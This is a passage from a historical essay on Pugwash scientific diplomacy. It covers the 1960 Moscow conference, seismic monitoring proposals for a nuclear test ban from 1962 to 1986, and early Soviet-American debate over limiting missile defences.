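Olšáková gives a less personal reason for the change. By 1960 both rival bodies, the Peace Council and the Federation, were in trouble. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French physicist who had led them, had died in 1958. Western governments regarded the Peace Council as a security threat, so its secretariat had to keep moving around Europe, and Moscow had cut its funding. The Federation's new president, Cecil Powell, also sat on the Continuing Committee of Pugwash and insisted on neutrality between the blocs. Khrushchev therefore gave up little by overruling the ministry that favoured the two organisations.

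### From April to November

The conference was supposed to meet in April 1960. Rotblat told a German colleague that the date was inconvenient for the Americans. Sachse found a more awkward reason in the committee's handwritten notes. Too few Americans who both liked Pugwash and had good contacts in Washington had accepted. The Soviet delegation was going to be large and distinguished, and the committee thought that such an unbalanced meeting, especially in Moscow, would offend American opinion, so it moved the conference to September.

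On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Soviet territory and captured its pilot. Later that month the Paris summit of the four nuclear powers collapsed. On 24 May Topchiev wrote to Rabinowitch to condemn the American government for sending a "military reconnaissance plane" into Soviet airspace. He sent copies to the other members of the Continuing Committee and encouraged them to criticise American policy publicly. An American who did so would have had little influence left in Washington. Rabinowitch replied in June that he and his colleagues were very unhappy about the setback to relations. He attributed it to "the shooting down of an American observation plane", whereas Topchiev had condemned the flight itself. Both men still wanted the conference to go ahead.

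Sachse suggests that if the conference had met in April, the scientists might have cleared up some technical disagreements about policing a test ban, and might perhaps have helped the Paris summit succeed. It is possible that they would have cleared up some disagreements, but doubtful that they would have helped the summit, because it broke down over the U-2 flight, which a conference of scientists would not have prevented.

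The American presidential election caused the next delay. Over the summer several Americans withdrew because they feared attacks at home if they went to Moscow during the campaign. The second postponement came to Topchiev as a "bolt from the blue". At a crisis meeting in London on 10 September, Jerome Wiesner explained the Americans' embarrassment to him. Wiesner, who was likely to become the president's science adviser if John F. Kennedy won, said that he and his colleagues had spent two years trying to get their government to support Pugwash. The committee discussed moving the conference to Vienna. Topchiev tried to calm the Americans by telling them how highly the Soviet Union thought of Pugwash, but this made them more nervous.

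The Americans got most of what they wanted. The conference would be private, and no one could issue publicity without consulting the committee, a rule Topchiev himself had suggested. Wiesner also thought the chemist Linus Pauling should stay away, because a Senate subcommittee was pursuing him for refusing to name his fellow campaigners.

As part of its break with Eaton, the committee had already decided in June to replace his assistant Betty Royon, who had provided much of the secretarial support since 1957. The break was meant to protect the committee's reputation for independence, but it gave Royon's job to Pavlichenko, who watched the conferences for the KGB. It is not clear how many of the Western members knew about his KGB role.

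The Americans stayed at home because they were afraid of senators and newspapers, not because Washington had ordered them to, and their fear was enough to postpone an international conference. The British came under gentler pressure. Their government asked John Cockcroft to assemble a team for Moscow that was scientifically strong and politically reliable. Its members could still say whatever they liked, but they were less independent than scientists whom Rotblat had invited directly.

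### Who came

The conference opened on 27 November, nineteen days after Kennedy's election. Topchiev led the largest Soviet delegation so far. It included Anatolii Aleksandrov, who had become director of the Institute of Atomic Energy after Kurchatov died in February, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. Vasilii Emelianov chaired the state committee on the use of atomic energy and headed the Soviet mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Because he held government office, a conversation with him was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

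The physicist Petr Kapitsa also came. Russell had invited him to the first conference in 1957, but the Soviet authorities stopped him from going and sent delegates of their own choice. In 1960 he could attend without leaving the country. The party still controlled the Soviet list, but Western scientists who travelled to Moscow could meet people it had not allowed to travel abroad.

Among the Americans were Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow, who would both soon advise Kennedy. They held no office in November and could promise nothing, but they were well placed to pass on what they heard, which might reach a president within weeks. Sachse thinks Pugwash began at this point to work as a channel to Washington as well as to Moscow. She mentions in particular the contact between Wiesner and Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at the Geneva test-ban talks in 1958.

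### Cordial or quarrelsome?

The conference's official statement, which Lüscher quotes, described the atmosphere of the discussions as "cordial and constructive". But in their internal report that December, the Soviet delegates wrote that arguments with the Americans, and accusations by them, had shaped the whole conference from the start. They singled out Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, who they said had repeatedly provoked disputes.

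Both the Soviet hosts and the American participants had reasons to want a friendly public statement. The hosts wanted a success. The Americans had risked their reputations to come and did not want to tell their critics that the week had been wasted. Pugwash also rested on the claim that scientists from hostile countries could reason together. Unless someone had walked out, the participants would probably have approved much the same wording however the discussions had gone.

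The Soviet delegates had the opposite incentive when they reported home. As in earlier years, they had to show that they had defended their government, which gave them a reason to describe criticism of it. They would probably have reported quarrels even if the week had been pleasant.

Although the internal report was confidential, the Soviet delegates had a strong reason to shade the truth in it, because they were writing for the people who decided whether they would go to the next conference. Lüscher recognizes this and remarks that the directives gave the arguments an almost predetermined character. He still concludes that the two accounts show that it was impossible in practice for the participants to suspend their national allegiances. The documents seem to support a weaker claim, that the Soviet delegates knew their superiors expected allegiance and made sure to report it.

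Some of the conflict between the texts is only apparent, since people can argue about inspections and remain cordial. The two governments still disagreed on a test ban, and even Rotblat, who had no need to impress the Central Committee, had found the Baden conference heated. We can be fairly confident that there were sharp arguments in Moscow, but we cannot tell from these two texts whether they dominated the conference.

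Later judgements of the conference are of limited help. Sachse writes that the overwhelming majority of participants from East and West considered it a rousing success, but her footnote cites Lüscher's chapter, so her account is not independent evidence. Petrova finds that the Soviet delegates promoted positions that fully matched the party's guidelines, such as complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests. She relies on office documents and the Soviet press, which were unlikely to record a delegate's private doubts. Her finding is probably right about the formal speeches but less informative about informal conversations.

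The two historians of the Soviet side also differ about publicity. Lüscher describes a press campaign and cites an article by Khrushchev on the front page of *Izvestiia* on 28 November. Petrova calls the coverage in the central press modest. One front page at the opening is compatible with modest coverage overall, and the Americans had asked for as little publicity as possible, so the restraint may have been a partial concession to them. Petrova adds that the newspapers wrote mainly about Eaton's arrival and Pugwash's approval of Soviet successes in space, perhaps the two subjects the American participants would least have wanted covered.

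### The first bilateral talks

The Soviet-American talks that Topchiev had promised Szilard in a letter of 31 August began as soon as the conference ended. They were the first meeting of what became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS), a series of talks only for specialists from the two countries. Later talks in the series turned to missile defence.

The Soviet delegates covered these talks in the same December report. They again told the party that they had kept to its line and that the Americans had been politically biased. But they also called the discussion of relations between the two countries candid, and Lüscher writes that they found it constructive and valued the new channel highly. They noted that it had given them another chance to make their main arguments.

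This comparison is more useful than the one between the report and the public statement. The same people were writing to the same readers about two meetings in the same few weeks, with the same reason to play up American hostility. They described the second meeting, the bilateral talks, more warmly, so it probably did go better. Their wish for those talks to continue is unlikely to explain the warmth, because they also wanted Pugwash to continue and still described that conference as one long argument.

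Emelianov and Fedorov also feared that the American government and press would obstruct this friendly flow of ideas and people. Blaming Washington was always safe in a Soviet report, but after two postponements the fear was also reasonable. The party could decide to continue the talks and Topchiev could then send out the invitations, but no American could guarantee that his colleagues would dare to accept them.

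The Soviet scientists who named Doty as a provoker probably did not seriously consider him a troublemaker. Szilard's health forced him to hand over his correspondence with Topchiev later in 1960, and he gave it to Doty, who headed SADS from March 1961. If the Soviet scientists had seriously objected to Doty, they could easily have said that they would rather deal with someone else. They may have complained about him for the benefit of their readers in Moscow, or they may have found a man who argued back worth talking to.

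### Czechoslovakia and the East European committees

The Soviet side also did some organising among its allies at the end of the conference, when representatives of the Soviet, Czechoslovak and Polish academies met and formed an Eastern bloc group of national Pugwash committees. On paper these committees resembled the national groups that scientists had formed in the West, but Olšáková shows that they worked differently, using Czechoslovakia as her main example.

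In July 1960 František Šorm, a biochemist and the president of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, received an invitation from Russell to the Moscow conference and decided to ignore it. Western scientists could ignore their invitations without consequences, and many did. But when the Soviet authorities heard that Czechoslovakia might not take part, they went to the Central Committee of the Czechoslovak Communist Party and forced a change of position. Olšáková writes that the Soviet authorities controlled the consultations from July to November and dictated which Czechoslovak scientists should travel. They needed a Czechoslovak delegation, and it did not much matter to them whom Russell had invited. Three professors went, and Šorm was not among them.

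This affects how much weight a Western listener should have given to agreement among Eastern delegates. The American in the earlier example thinks there is a 20% chance that Moscow would accept two foreign inspectors, and moves to 60% when an instructed Soviet delegate says it would. A Czechoslovak and a Pole then tell him the same thing. If the three had separate sources, and each was six times as likely to say it if it was true as if it was false, he should now be about 98% confident. If Moscow told all three what to say, the second and third statements add no evidence, and he should stay at 60%.

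After hosting the 1964 Pugwash conference at Karlovy Vary, members of the Czechoslovak committee proposed a peace institute for Eastern Europe and planned a visit to Prague by Doty, Henry Kissinger and another Harvard professor in May 1965. The party leadership in Prague rejected both plans under pressure from Moscow. Two other Czechoslovak proposals, for Pugwash study groups on European security and on biological warfare, went ahead because the Soviets consented. Olšáková rightly says that Soviet control was never total, but Czechoslovak scientists could expect to carry out an idea only if Moscow did not object.

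The committee's secretary, Theodor Němec, was also a long-term agent of the Czechoslovak and Soviet intelligence services. In August 1968 the armies of the Warsaw Pact occupied Czechoslovakia to end its political reforms. When the Continuing Committee met in Nice that September, the Soviets ordered Šorm and Ivan Málek, the two senior Czechoslovak members of Pugwash, to stay in Prague. Němec came alone, defended his country's policies, and appealed to the principle that no state may intervene by force in the affairs of another. At the next Pugwash conference, in the Soviet city of Sochi in October 1969, he asked the committee not to discuss Czechoslovakia.

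The speaker may have been representing the Czechoslovak Academy in both speeches. The Academy sent him to Nice when many people in Prague still hoped to save some of the reforms, but by the time he went to Sochi, the Soviets had regained control of the city. Alternatively, the first speech may have been his own opinion and the second given on orders.

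## Seismic stations on Soviet soil: the proposal of 1962 and the agreement of 1986

Policing a ban on underground nuclear tests required instruments on Soviet territory, and only the Soviet authorities could allow them there. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed seismic stations, but the two governments could not agree on a treaty that would have used them. In 1986 a private American group signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and six weeks later it had a station running near the main Soviet test site.

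### Telling a test from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away. An explosion deep underground mostly sends out seismic waves, as earthquakes do. Seismologists can often tell the two apart because an explosion first pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes some places away and pulls others towards it. To see this difference, they need clear records from several sides. If the tremor is weak and the stations are far away, background noise hides the first movement.

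In April 1958 President Eisenhower insisted that scientists agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a test ban, and Khrushchev accepted a month later, as Physics Today recounts. The experts met in Geneva that summer and agreed on a network of 170 control posts. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, they expected it to detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would work at the posts, or how the organisation in charge would decide to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, unexplained tremors equivalent to five kilotons or more might alone lead to 100 demands for inspection a year.

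The Soviet delegates at the 1959 Pugwash conference in Baden had orders to dismiss this problem, but a Soviet scientist admitted it the next year in official talks. At a meeting on seismic research in Geneva in May 1960, the geophysicist Mikhail Sadovskii said that the Soviet side would be completely satisfied if the scientists could soon learn to identify five-kiloton explosions. He feared that if they also tried to identify much smaller ones, they might fail at both. Jacobson and Stein (1966), who describe the meeting in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call this perhaps the most candid public admission of the difficulty by any official Soviet representative in the negotiations.

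Sadovskii was candid, but he had no control over policy. After the Paris summit collapsed that month, the Soviet diplomat Semyon Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union would have no programme of test explosions for research. This embarrassed the Soviet scientists, who had been discussing such research with the Americans almost every day. When the Americans asked about it, Sadovskii could only reply that such explosions were unnecessary without definite signs that a control system was coming.

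### Six scientists and a sealed box

A "black box" was a seismic station that could run without staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* of November 1962 describes how the system would work. Sealed instruments would record tremors inside a country that had promised not to test. From time to time the boxes would go to an international authority, which would check them and analyse the records. It could then compare these with records from ordinary stations and decide which tremors still needed an explanation.

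This would spare the Soviet Union a permanent foreign staff at dozens of posts. But someone had to make sure the host country could not tamper with the boxes.

Before the Pugwash proposal, the United States had suggested in the official negotiations that unmanned seismic stations might supplement the manned posts and inspections. In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed a much larger role for the unmanned stations. Their joint statement outlined a large-scale system that would give the international commission enough data to need "very few on-site inspections". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the text in November.

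The FAS newsletter does not name the six. Under the Pugwash rule they signed as individual scientists, so no government had undertaken to build anything. Many experts attended the two conferences that Pugwash held in England that summer, first in Cambridge and then in London. Those at Cambridge included the Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko, the American oceanographer Walter Munk and the British geophysicist Edward Bullard.

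In November 1961, according to Time, the Soviet Union withdrew its earlier offer and rejected all on-site inspection as a way of bringing in "NATO spies". Ten months later, three Soviet scientists signed a statement that assumed there would be a few inspections. Either they had departed from their government's position in writing, or someone in Moscow had allowed them to try out a new one.

The second explanation is more likely, given how little freedom Soviet delegates had on much smaller matters. In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, the American strategist Donald Brennan (1963) describes an attempt to found an international journal on arms control. He sat on its editorial board with two other Americans, three Britons and three Soviet members, who included Topchiev and Pavlichenko. The Soviet members visibly wanted the journal, but there were clearly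 strict limits on what they could accept. In London they finally reported that no Russian edition could circulate in the Soviet Union for the time being. Delegates who could not agree to a journal without permission are unlikely to have signed a statement on inspecting their own country without it.

Brennan also describes how an idea might travel from a conversation to Moscow. He explained to four Soviet participants that a government could fit nuclear weapons with combination locks and keep the combinations at a distant headquarters, so that a field commander could not fire them on his own. Three of the four showed no interest. The physicist Lev Artsimovich studied a sketch of the scheme for less than a minute and pointed out that the headquarters would become an attractive target. He put the sketch in his pocket, and Brennan had no doubt that Artsimovich would take the idea home.

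### What the boxes could save

The number of inspections mattered because nobody could visit every doubtful tremor. The United States first asked for 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In May 1961 it proposed a sliding scale, which Jacobson and Stein describe in detail. It would allow 12 inspections if seismologists located up to 60 tremors above a certain magnitude, plus one for every five additional tremors, up to a maximum of 20.

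Suppose that 60 doubtful tremors occur in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose at random, 12 inspections give them a 69% chance of visiting at least one test site, seven give 47%, and three give 23%. If black boxes allow seismologists to identify 45 of the 60 tremors as earthquakes, three inspections among the remaining 15 give a 74% chance, which is better than 12 inspections without the boxes. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better in every case, but the boxes would still make each inspection more likely to reach a test site.

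The saving depends on how many tremors can be explained using the boxes, and so on the number and location of the boxes. The six scientists had written about a large-scale system, but that December the Soviet government proposed three boxes on its territory.

### From London to Khrushchev's letter

Khrushchev, or at least someone drafting for him, quickly took an interest in the idea. *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (1962), published by the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, is a transcript of a White House discussion held only three weeks after the London conference. In it, Kennedy reads aloud from a private letter by Khrushchev. Kennedy saw little advantage in the proposed five-year pause in testing, which nobody would police. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, asked whether it would make a difference if the proposal included "those automatic stations".

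The FAS newsletter also reports repeated signs of official Soviet interest after the Pugwash statement. This sequence is consistent with the Soviet scientists having carried the idea home, but also with Moscow having approved the statement in advance. If Moscow did approve it, Pugwash helped the Soviet government present its next proposal as one that American scientists already supported. The Americans who signed would have lost nothing by this, provided they believed what they signed.

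The Soviet offer of three boxes was public by 19 December, when a member of the British Parliament asked about it. The minister Joseph Godber replied that unmanned stations could help with detection and, if correctly placed, to some degree with identification. But he said they could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on the same day and suggested that a test ban was a far simpler question to solve than the Cuban crisis, which had brought them close to nuclear war in October. He offered the three automatic stations and, more importantly, accepted two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. In January he agreed to move two of the stations to places that suited Kennedy better. He had therefore accepted both parts of the six scientists' proposal, on a much smaller scale.

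### Two to four, or eight to ten?

Khrushchev believed, or claimed to believe, that the Americans had already said his number would be enough. He wrote in the letter that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had mentioned two to four inspections a year to Vasilii Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October. Kennedy replied on 28 December that there seemed to have been a misunderstanding. Dean said the only number he had mentioned to Kuznetsov was between eight and ten.

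Jerome Wiesner, by then Kennedy's science adviser, may have added to the confusion. By later accounts, he told Evgenii Fedorov that autumn that Moscow could break the deadlock by renewing its old offer of about three inspections. Kennedy could then lower his own number, and the two governments could bargain from there. These accounts rest on recollection, and we do not have the words Fedorov passed on. If they are right, someone in Moscow may have mistaken Wiesner's suggested opening offer for the number Washington would finally accept.

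Neither Dean nor Wiesner was an independent participant, since both worked for the president. But they were speaking informally, which had seemed to work well before. On 15 August they had met Kuznetsov in Dean's hotel room in Geneva, together with Adrian Fisher of the American disarmament agency. According to their report, the Office of the Historian's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, both sides spoke so freely that there was "no misunderstanding of position in either direction". They had explained that an agreement would have to satisfy Congress and the American public as well as officials. Four months later, the leaders of the two countries disagreed about what Dean had offered.

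The claim that Moscow took informal American remarks for an offer has to account for the history of the numbers:

| Date | Soviet limit on inspections per year | American demand |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| May–June 1961 | 3 | 12 to 20 |
| November 1961 | none | 12 to 20 |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| March 1963 | 3 | 7 |

The table shows that Khrushchev did not need Dean or Wiesner to give him the number three. His diplomats had first proposed it on 26 July 1960. In Vienna in June 1961, he told Kennedy that more than three would amount to espionage. In December 1962 he returned to a position he had abandoned a year earlier.

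The remarks might still explain why Khrushchev returned to it. He had publicly refused all inspections, and reversing that position would have been easier to defend in Moscow if he could say that it would secure a treaty. In April 1963 he gave a similar account to the American editor Norman Cousins, saying that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because he understood that the Americans would agree, and that the American demand for more had then made him look foolish.

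Khrushchev had an obvious reason to say this, since it made the Americans responsible for the failure. But he first made the claim about Dean in a private letter to Kennedy, who could immediately check it. If he had only wanted to embarrass Kennedy, he would probably have chosen a public speech.

Soviet diplomatic habits help explain the mistake. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American account of talks with Kuznetsov, describes him reading aloud, in English, a memorandum from Khrushchev that demanded a maximum of two or three automatic stations and two or three inspections by invitation. A diplomat who took his numbers from his leader's memorandum might well have assumed that an American ambassador's number had similar authority. If Dean or Wiesner was only thinking aloud, little in Kuznetsov's or Fedorov's experience of the Soviet system would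 have helped them recognise it.

Moscow had some warning, however, that Dean could not commit his government. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, recalled in March 1963 that Dean had said the previous July that it might become possible to do without international control stations. Washington had quickly announced that his remark was not American policy. But the Western draft treaty of 27 August relied on stations run by each country under international supervision, and a hopeful Soviet official might have concluded that Dean's remarks tended to anticipate Western policy.

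Khrushchev probably believed that three inspections might be enough, and informal American remarks probably encouraged him. It is much less likely that these remarks alone led to the offer, or that a clearer conversation would have led to a treaty. The Americans wanted more than three inspections, and each side would still have had to decide whether to accept the other's number.

The talks that followed soon stalled over the number of inspections. On 16 January 1963, the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations and agreed to send data from some or all of them to an international centre. The American minutes, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, also record that William Foster, who led the American side, presented suggestions for automatic stations in the United States. These offers went beyond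 what anyone at Pugwash could have promised. But six days later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, Foster argued against Gromyko's view that the talks should avoid technical matters. He said he could not judge how many inspections would be enough without knowing more about the system they would belong to.

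Foster was right, but his own government had not worked out the system either. In the *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner complained that the United States had no clear position on many of the questions that would determine how a treaty worked. In a later *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he told Kennedy that the talks had reached "a complete impasse" between a Soviet maximum of three and an American minimum of seven. Officials had considered falling back to five or six, but there was no sign that Moscow would accept this, and Wiesner thought that Khrushchev might not want any test ban at that point.

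### A treaty without underground tests

On 25 July 1963 American, British and Soviet representatives in Moscow initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Each country could watch for the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. Wiesner remembers in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986) that Kennedy was very disappointed not to get a ban on all tests.

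The six scientists' technical solution played no part in the treaty. They had tried to solve the problem of underground tests, and the governments reached agreement only by giving up on solving it. British Pugwash (2025), the organisation's British group, still credits the 1962 meeting and the international discussions that followed it with influencing the treaty. A strong form of this claim is hard to support, but the proposal may have helped to keep the governments talking in the winter of 1962–63, or to persuade Kennedy that Khrushchev was serious.

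Pugwash returned to the unsolved part at its next conference, in Dubrovnik that September. A working group recommended that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain start a joint seismological programme and exchange all their records of explosions and earthquakes. The proceedings (Pugwash, 1963) also list a proposal for an international seismic station in a quiet and politically suitable place, with specialists from several countries. The governments meanwhile moved their tests underground, where they carried out more than 1,500 over the next thirty years.

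### A private American group in Kazakhstan

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration continued testing, arguing in part that it could not be sure of detecting Soviet violations of a ban. This gave American supporters of a ban a reason to show that seismologists could detect violations.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organisation based in New York, opposed nuclear testing and had no official role in arms control. Its senior scientist Thomas Cochran, a nuclear physicist, began discussions with the Soviet Academy. Adrian DeWind, for the NRDC, and Evgenii Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president, signed an agreement in Moscow on 28 May 1986, according to Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the project, *Советско-американский проект*.

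According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, the agreement allowed American scientists to set up three stations within 125 miles (200 kilometres) of the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In return, Soviet scientists could set up three on non-government land at a comparable distance from the American test site in Nevada. The two sides planned to run the stations for a year.

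The people involved in this agreement knew each other partly through contacts that Pugwash had helped to start, though Pugwash did not negotiate the agreement or run the stations. The physicist Frank von Hippel traces quiet discussions between American and Soviet scientists from the first Pugwash conference to the Gorbachev years, when these discussions became more important. Von Hippel was active in the Federation of American Scientists, and Velikhov led a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat. The two men organised a workshop on test-ban verification in Moscow in the week before the NRDC signed. Cochran later received an award named after Szilard for negotiating and carrying out the agreement.

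### What Velikhov could deliver

Velikhov held the same post at the Academy that Topchiev had held in the 1950s, and he too had access to the party's top leaders. The physicist Roald Sagdeev, who had known him since their early careers, co-wrote an obituary that calls him the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's efforts to end the arms race. But Velikhov could not by himself open a military region of Kazakhstan to Americans.

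Six officials signed a memorandum on the project on 25 June: the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze; the party secretary responsible for the arms industry; a deputy chairman of the KGB; the defence minister; Efim Slavskii, who still ran the nuclear weapons ministry; and Anatolii Aleksandrov, by then president of the Academy. Slavskii had been one of Topchiev's allies in 1958, when the Academy offered to host Szilard's proposed talks.

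The party leadership accepted their recommendations on 9 July. In the resolution, published as the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), it did the following:

- It told the Foreign Ministry to inform the American side that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement and would take steps to carry it out.
- It instructed the Academy to form a team, appointed Velikhov to lead it, and made the Academy responsible for receiving the foreigners.
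- It ordered the party's propaganda department to publicise the project, with an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report that would include interviews with the Americans.

Velikhov had signed the agreement six weeks before this resolution. When the party leadership approved it, the Americans were already in the country, and they set up their first station that same day, according to Berger, Brune and colleagues in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. In 1958, by contrast, Topchiev had waited for the leadership's answer before writing to the Americans. Velikhov may have had Gorbachev's informal approval from the start, or he may have taken a risk and made it awkward for the ministries to refuse. Either way, the Americans could rely on his commitment only because the people who controlled the army, the test site and the borders agreed to honour it.

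Velikhov described the project differently in public. In Papers Past's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a New Zealand newspaper report, he says the authorities had agreed to let Soviet scientists cooperate with the Americans independently. He explained that the project was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed a joint one. His description was accurate about the Americans, but the Soviet government had endorsed the agreement, and the party had appointed the leader and arranged the publicity.

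In June, one of the San Diego seismologists chosen for the project had told the Los Angeles Times that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific reasons, but that the experiments could still be valuable. He was probably right on both points. The propaganda campaign of 1957 had used Pugwash to support a test ban without any inspection, whereas in 1986 the party was advertising a measure that Western scientists could check with their own instruments.

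### Nevada, and the end of the Soviet pause

Karkaralinsk, about 1,800 miles south-east of Moscow, had the first station and became the Americans' main base. Teams of two took turns there. In late July the seismologist Jonathan Berger said he was very pleased with the amount of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*. There were no Soviet nuclear tests to record yet, but records of natural tremors and background noise would help seismologists work out how small an explosion such stations could detect. By the end of October all three stations were running.

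The American part of the agreement went less smoothly. The NRDC could bring seismologists and modern equipment and look for private land in Nevada, but American officials decided where Soviet visitors could travel. In October the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that these officials would not let the Soviet scientists visit the sites for their equipment because the scientists did not represent the Soviet government.

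This objection was strange, because the Soviet party leadership had appointed the team's leader. The Soviet Union had made the opposite decision when it admitted Americans to Kazakhstan who really did not represent their government. The administration may simply not have wanted to help a project that undermined its case against a test ban. The Soviet Academy could provide access to a closed region near a nuclear test site, while the NRDC could not guarantee its guests a visit to seismometers on private land in an open country.

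The two organisations found other ways to continue. The NRDC planned to send data from the Nevada stations to San Diego by microwave. In mid-October it agreed with the Academy to build a computer network linking all six stations to the laboratories and to offices in Moscow and Washington.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *It's Encouraging*, published that summer, noted that Moscow had approved the stations shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss how to verify a test ban. The timing suggests that the approval led to the agreement, but it need not have, since Gorbachev wanted both the stations and the talks.

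The Soviet pause in testing ended in February 1987. By most accounts, the Soviet side then required the Americans to switch off their instruments during nuclear tests. The Americans had been allowed to measure the ground near the test site, but this was a serious limit because their stations apparently could not record at close range the explosions that a treaty would require them to detect.

The scientists therefore used chemical explosions instead. In the first week of September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large ones in the region of the test site. They wanted to demonstrate how sensitive the three stations were and to study how well high-frequency seismic waves travelled through the rock. The experiments revealed nothing about Soviet warheads.

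## Limits on missile defence, 1964–1972

In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, American scientists argued that the superpowers should stop building defences against nuclear missiles. The Soviet delegation rejected the idea. In May 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which left each superpower with only a token defence. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) repeats the common claim that Pugwash helped lay the foundations for the treaty. This claim is easier to defend than the one about the test ban, because several of the Soviet scientists who heard the American argument advised their government, and at least one of them seems to have changed his mind.

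An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. The Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who argued for missile defence at Udaipur, was a mechanical engineer and a former deputy director of Kurchatov's institute. He was also a vice-president of the Academy and led the Soviet Pugwash group after Topchiev's death. Much of the debate about the treaty concerns whether the Americans persuaded him, and whom he then told.

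### A defence that leads to more missiles

An invented example illustrates the American argument, which runs against common sense. Two rivals each have 200 missiles with one warhead apiece, and a surprise attack by either would destroy half of the other's. The victim could still fire back 100, which should be enough to deter an attack. If one country then builds a defence that can stop 80 warheads, only 20 of its rival's surviving 100 would get through. To get 100 through again, the rival would need 180 surviving missiles, and therefore 360 in all.

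The country facing the defence will probably build even more missiles. Missiles take years to produce, and its planners do not know how good the defence will be by then. If they fear that it might stop 150 warheads, they will want 500 missiles. The country with the defence then faces 500 missiles instead of 200, whether or not its interceptors work, and has a reason to build more missiles of its own.

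Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous, because if each side feared an attack, each would have a reason to attack first. In the example, a country that attacks first has to intercept only the 100 missiles its enemy has left, while a country that waits may have to intercept all 200.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (Rani, 2022) calls this the strategic stability argument. The Americans had worked it out at home before they brought it to Pugwash, and scientists were not the only people to put it to the Soviet side. PIR Center (2024) quotes the memoirs of Anatolii Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about a lunch with William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, on 16 January 1964, shortly before the scientists met in Udaipur. Foster argued that both countries could give up large ABM systems, which he thought would cost at least $15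 to 20 billion.

### "Defense is moral"

PIR Center summarises the Soviet position at the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". On this view, an interceptor saves people from a missile aimed at their city, so there was no reason to ban it. Millionshchikov later recalled that in 1964 his side had not even thought it necessary to analyse the American proposal. Memories of the destruction in the Second World War were too vivid for the delegates to put such an idea to the Soviet public, or to themselves.

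He said this in Moscow in December 1967, at a meeting of SADS, the bilateral study group that had grown out of the 1960 conference. The American side's long record, which survives as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, shows Soviet participants making the case for defence more fully.

The aerospace engineer Anatolii Blagonravov asked the Americans to imagine a screen in the atmosphere that stopped every missile. He said everybody would consider this a good thing. He admitted that no existing defence was perfect and that defences might affect how many missiles the other side built. But he did not accept that defences led the other side to make its missiles more accurate, powerful or reliable. He argued that engineers would make those improvements after every scientific advance, whether or not there were defences to penetrate.

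Jerome Wiesner, by then back at MIT, agreed with part of this. If both countries gave up all their missiles, he said, a defence might protect them against a few that someone had hidden. But if each kept a small deterrent of 100 or 200 missiles, a defence would be extremely unsettling. To take an invented example, interceptors that can stop 80 warheads would block most of a 100-warhead retaliatory strike but very little of a 2,000-warhead one.

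The two sides also disagreed about what to limit first. In 1964 the Americans wanted a separate ban on missile defences. The Soviet side insisted on dealing with offensive and defensive weapons together, citing a proposal Gromyko had made at the United Nations in 1962. Under it, each superpower would keep a small "umbrella" of missiles while the world disarmed. The newsletter Pugwash (1964) claimed there was "little doubt" that discussions at its conferences had inspired Gromyko. Its evidence was that similar ideas were discussed at Pugwash and in the official negotiations. This is weak evidence, since both groups were working on the same problem.

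### The Soviet-American group after 1960

Scientists could not settle questions like these in a few speeches at a large annual conference. Kubbig (1996) argues in *Communicators in the Cold War* that they needed smaller, more effective meetings, which SADS provided.

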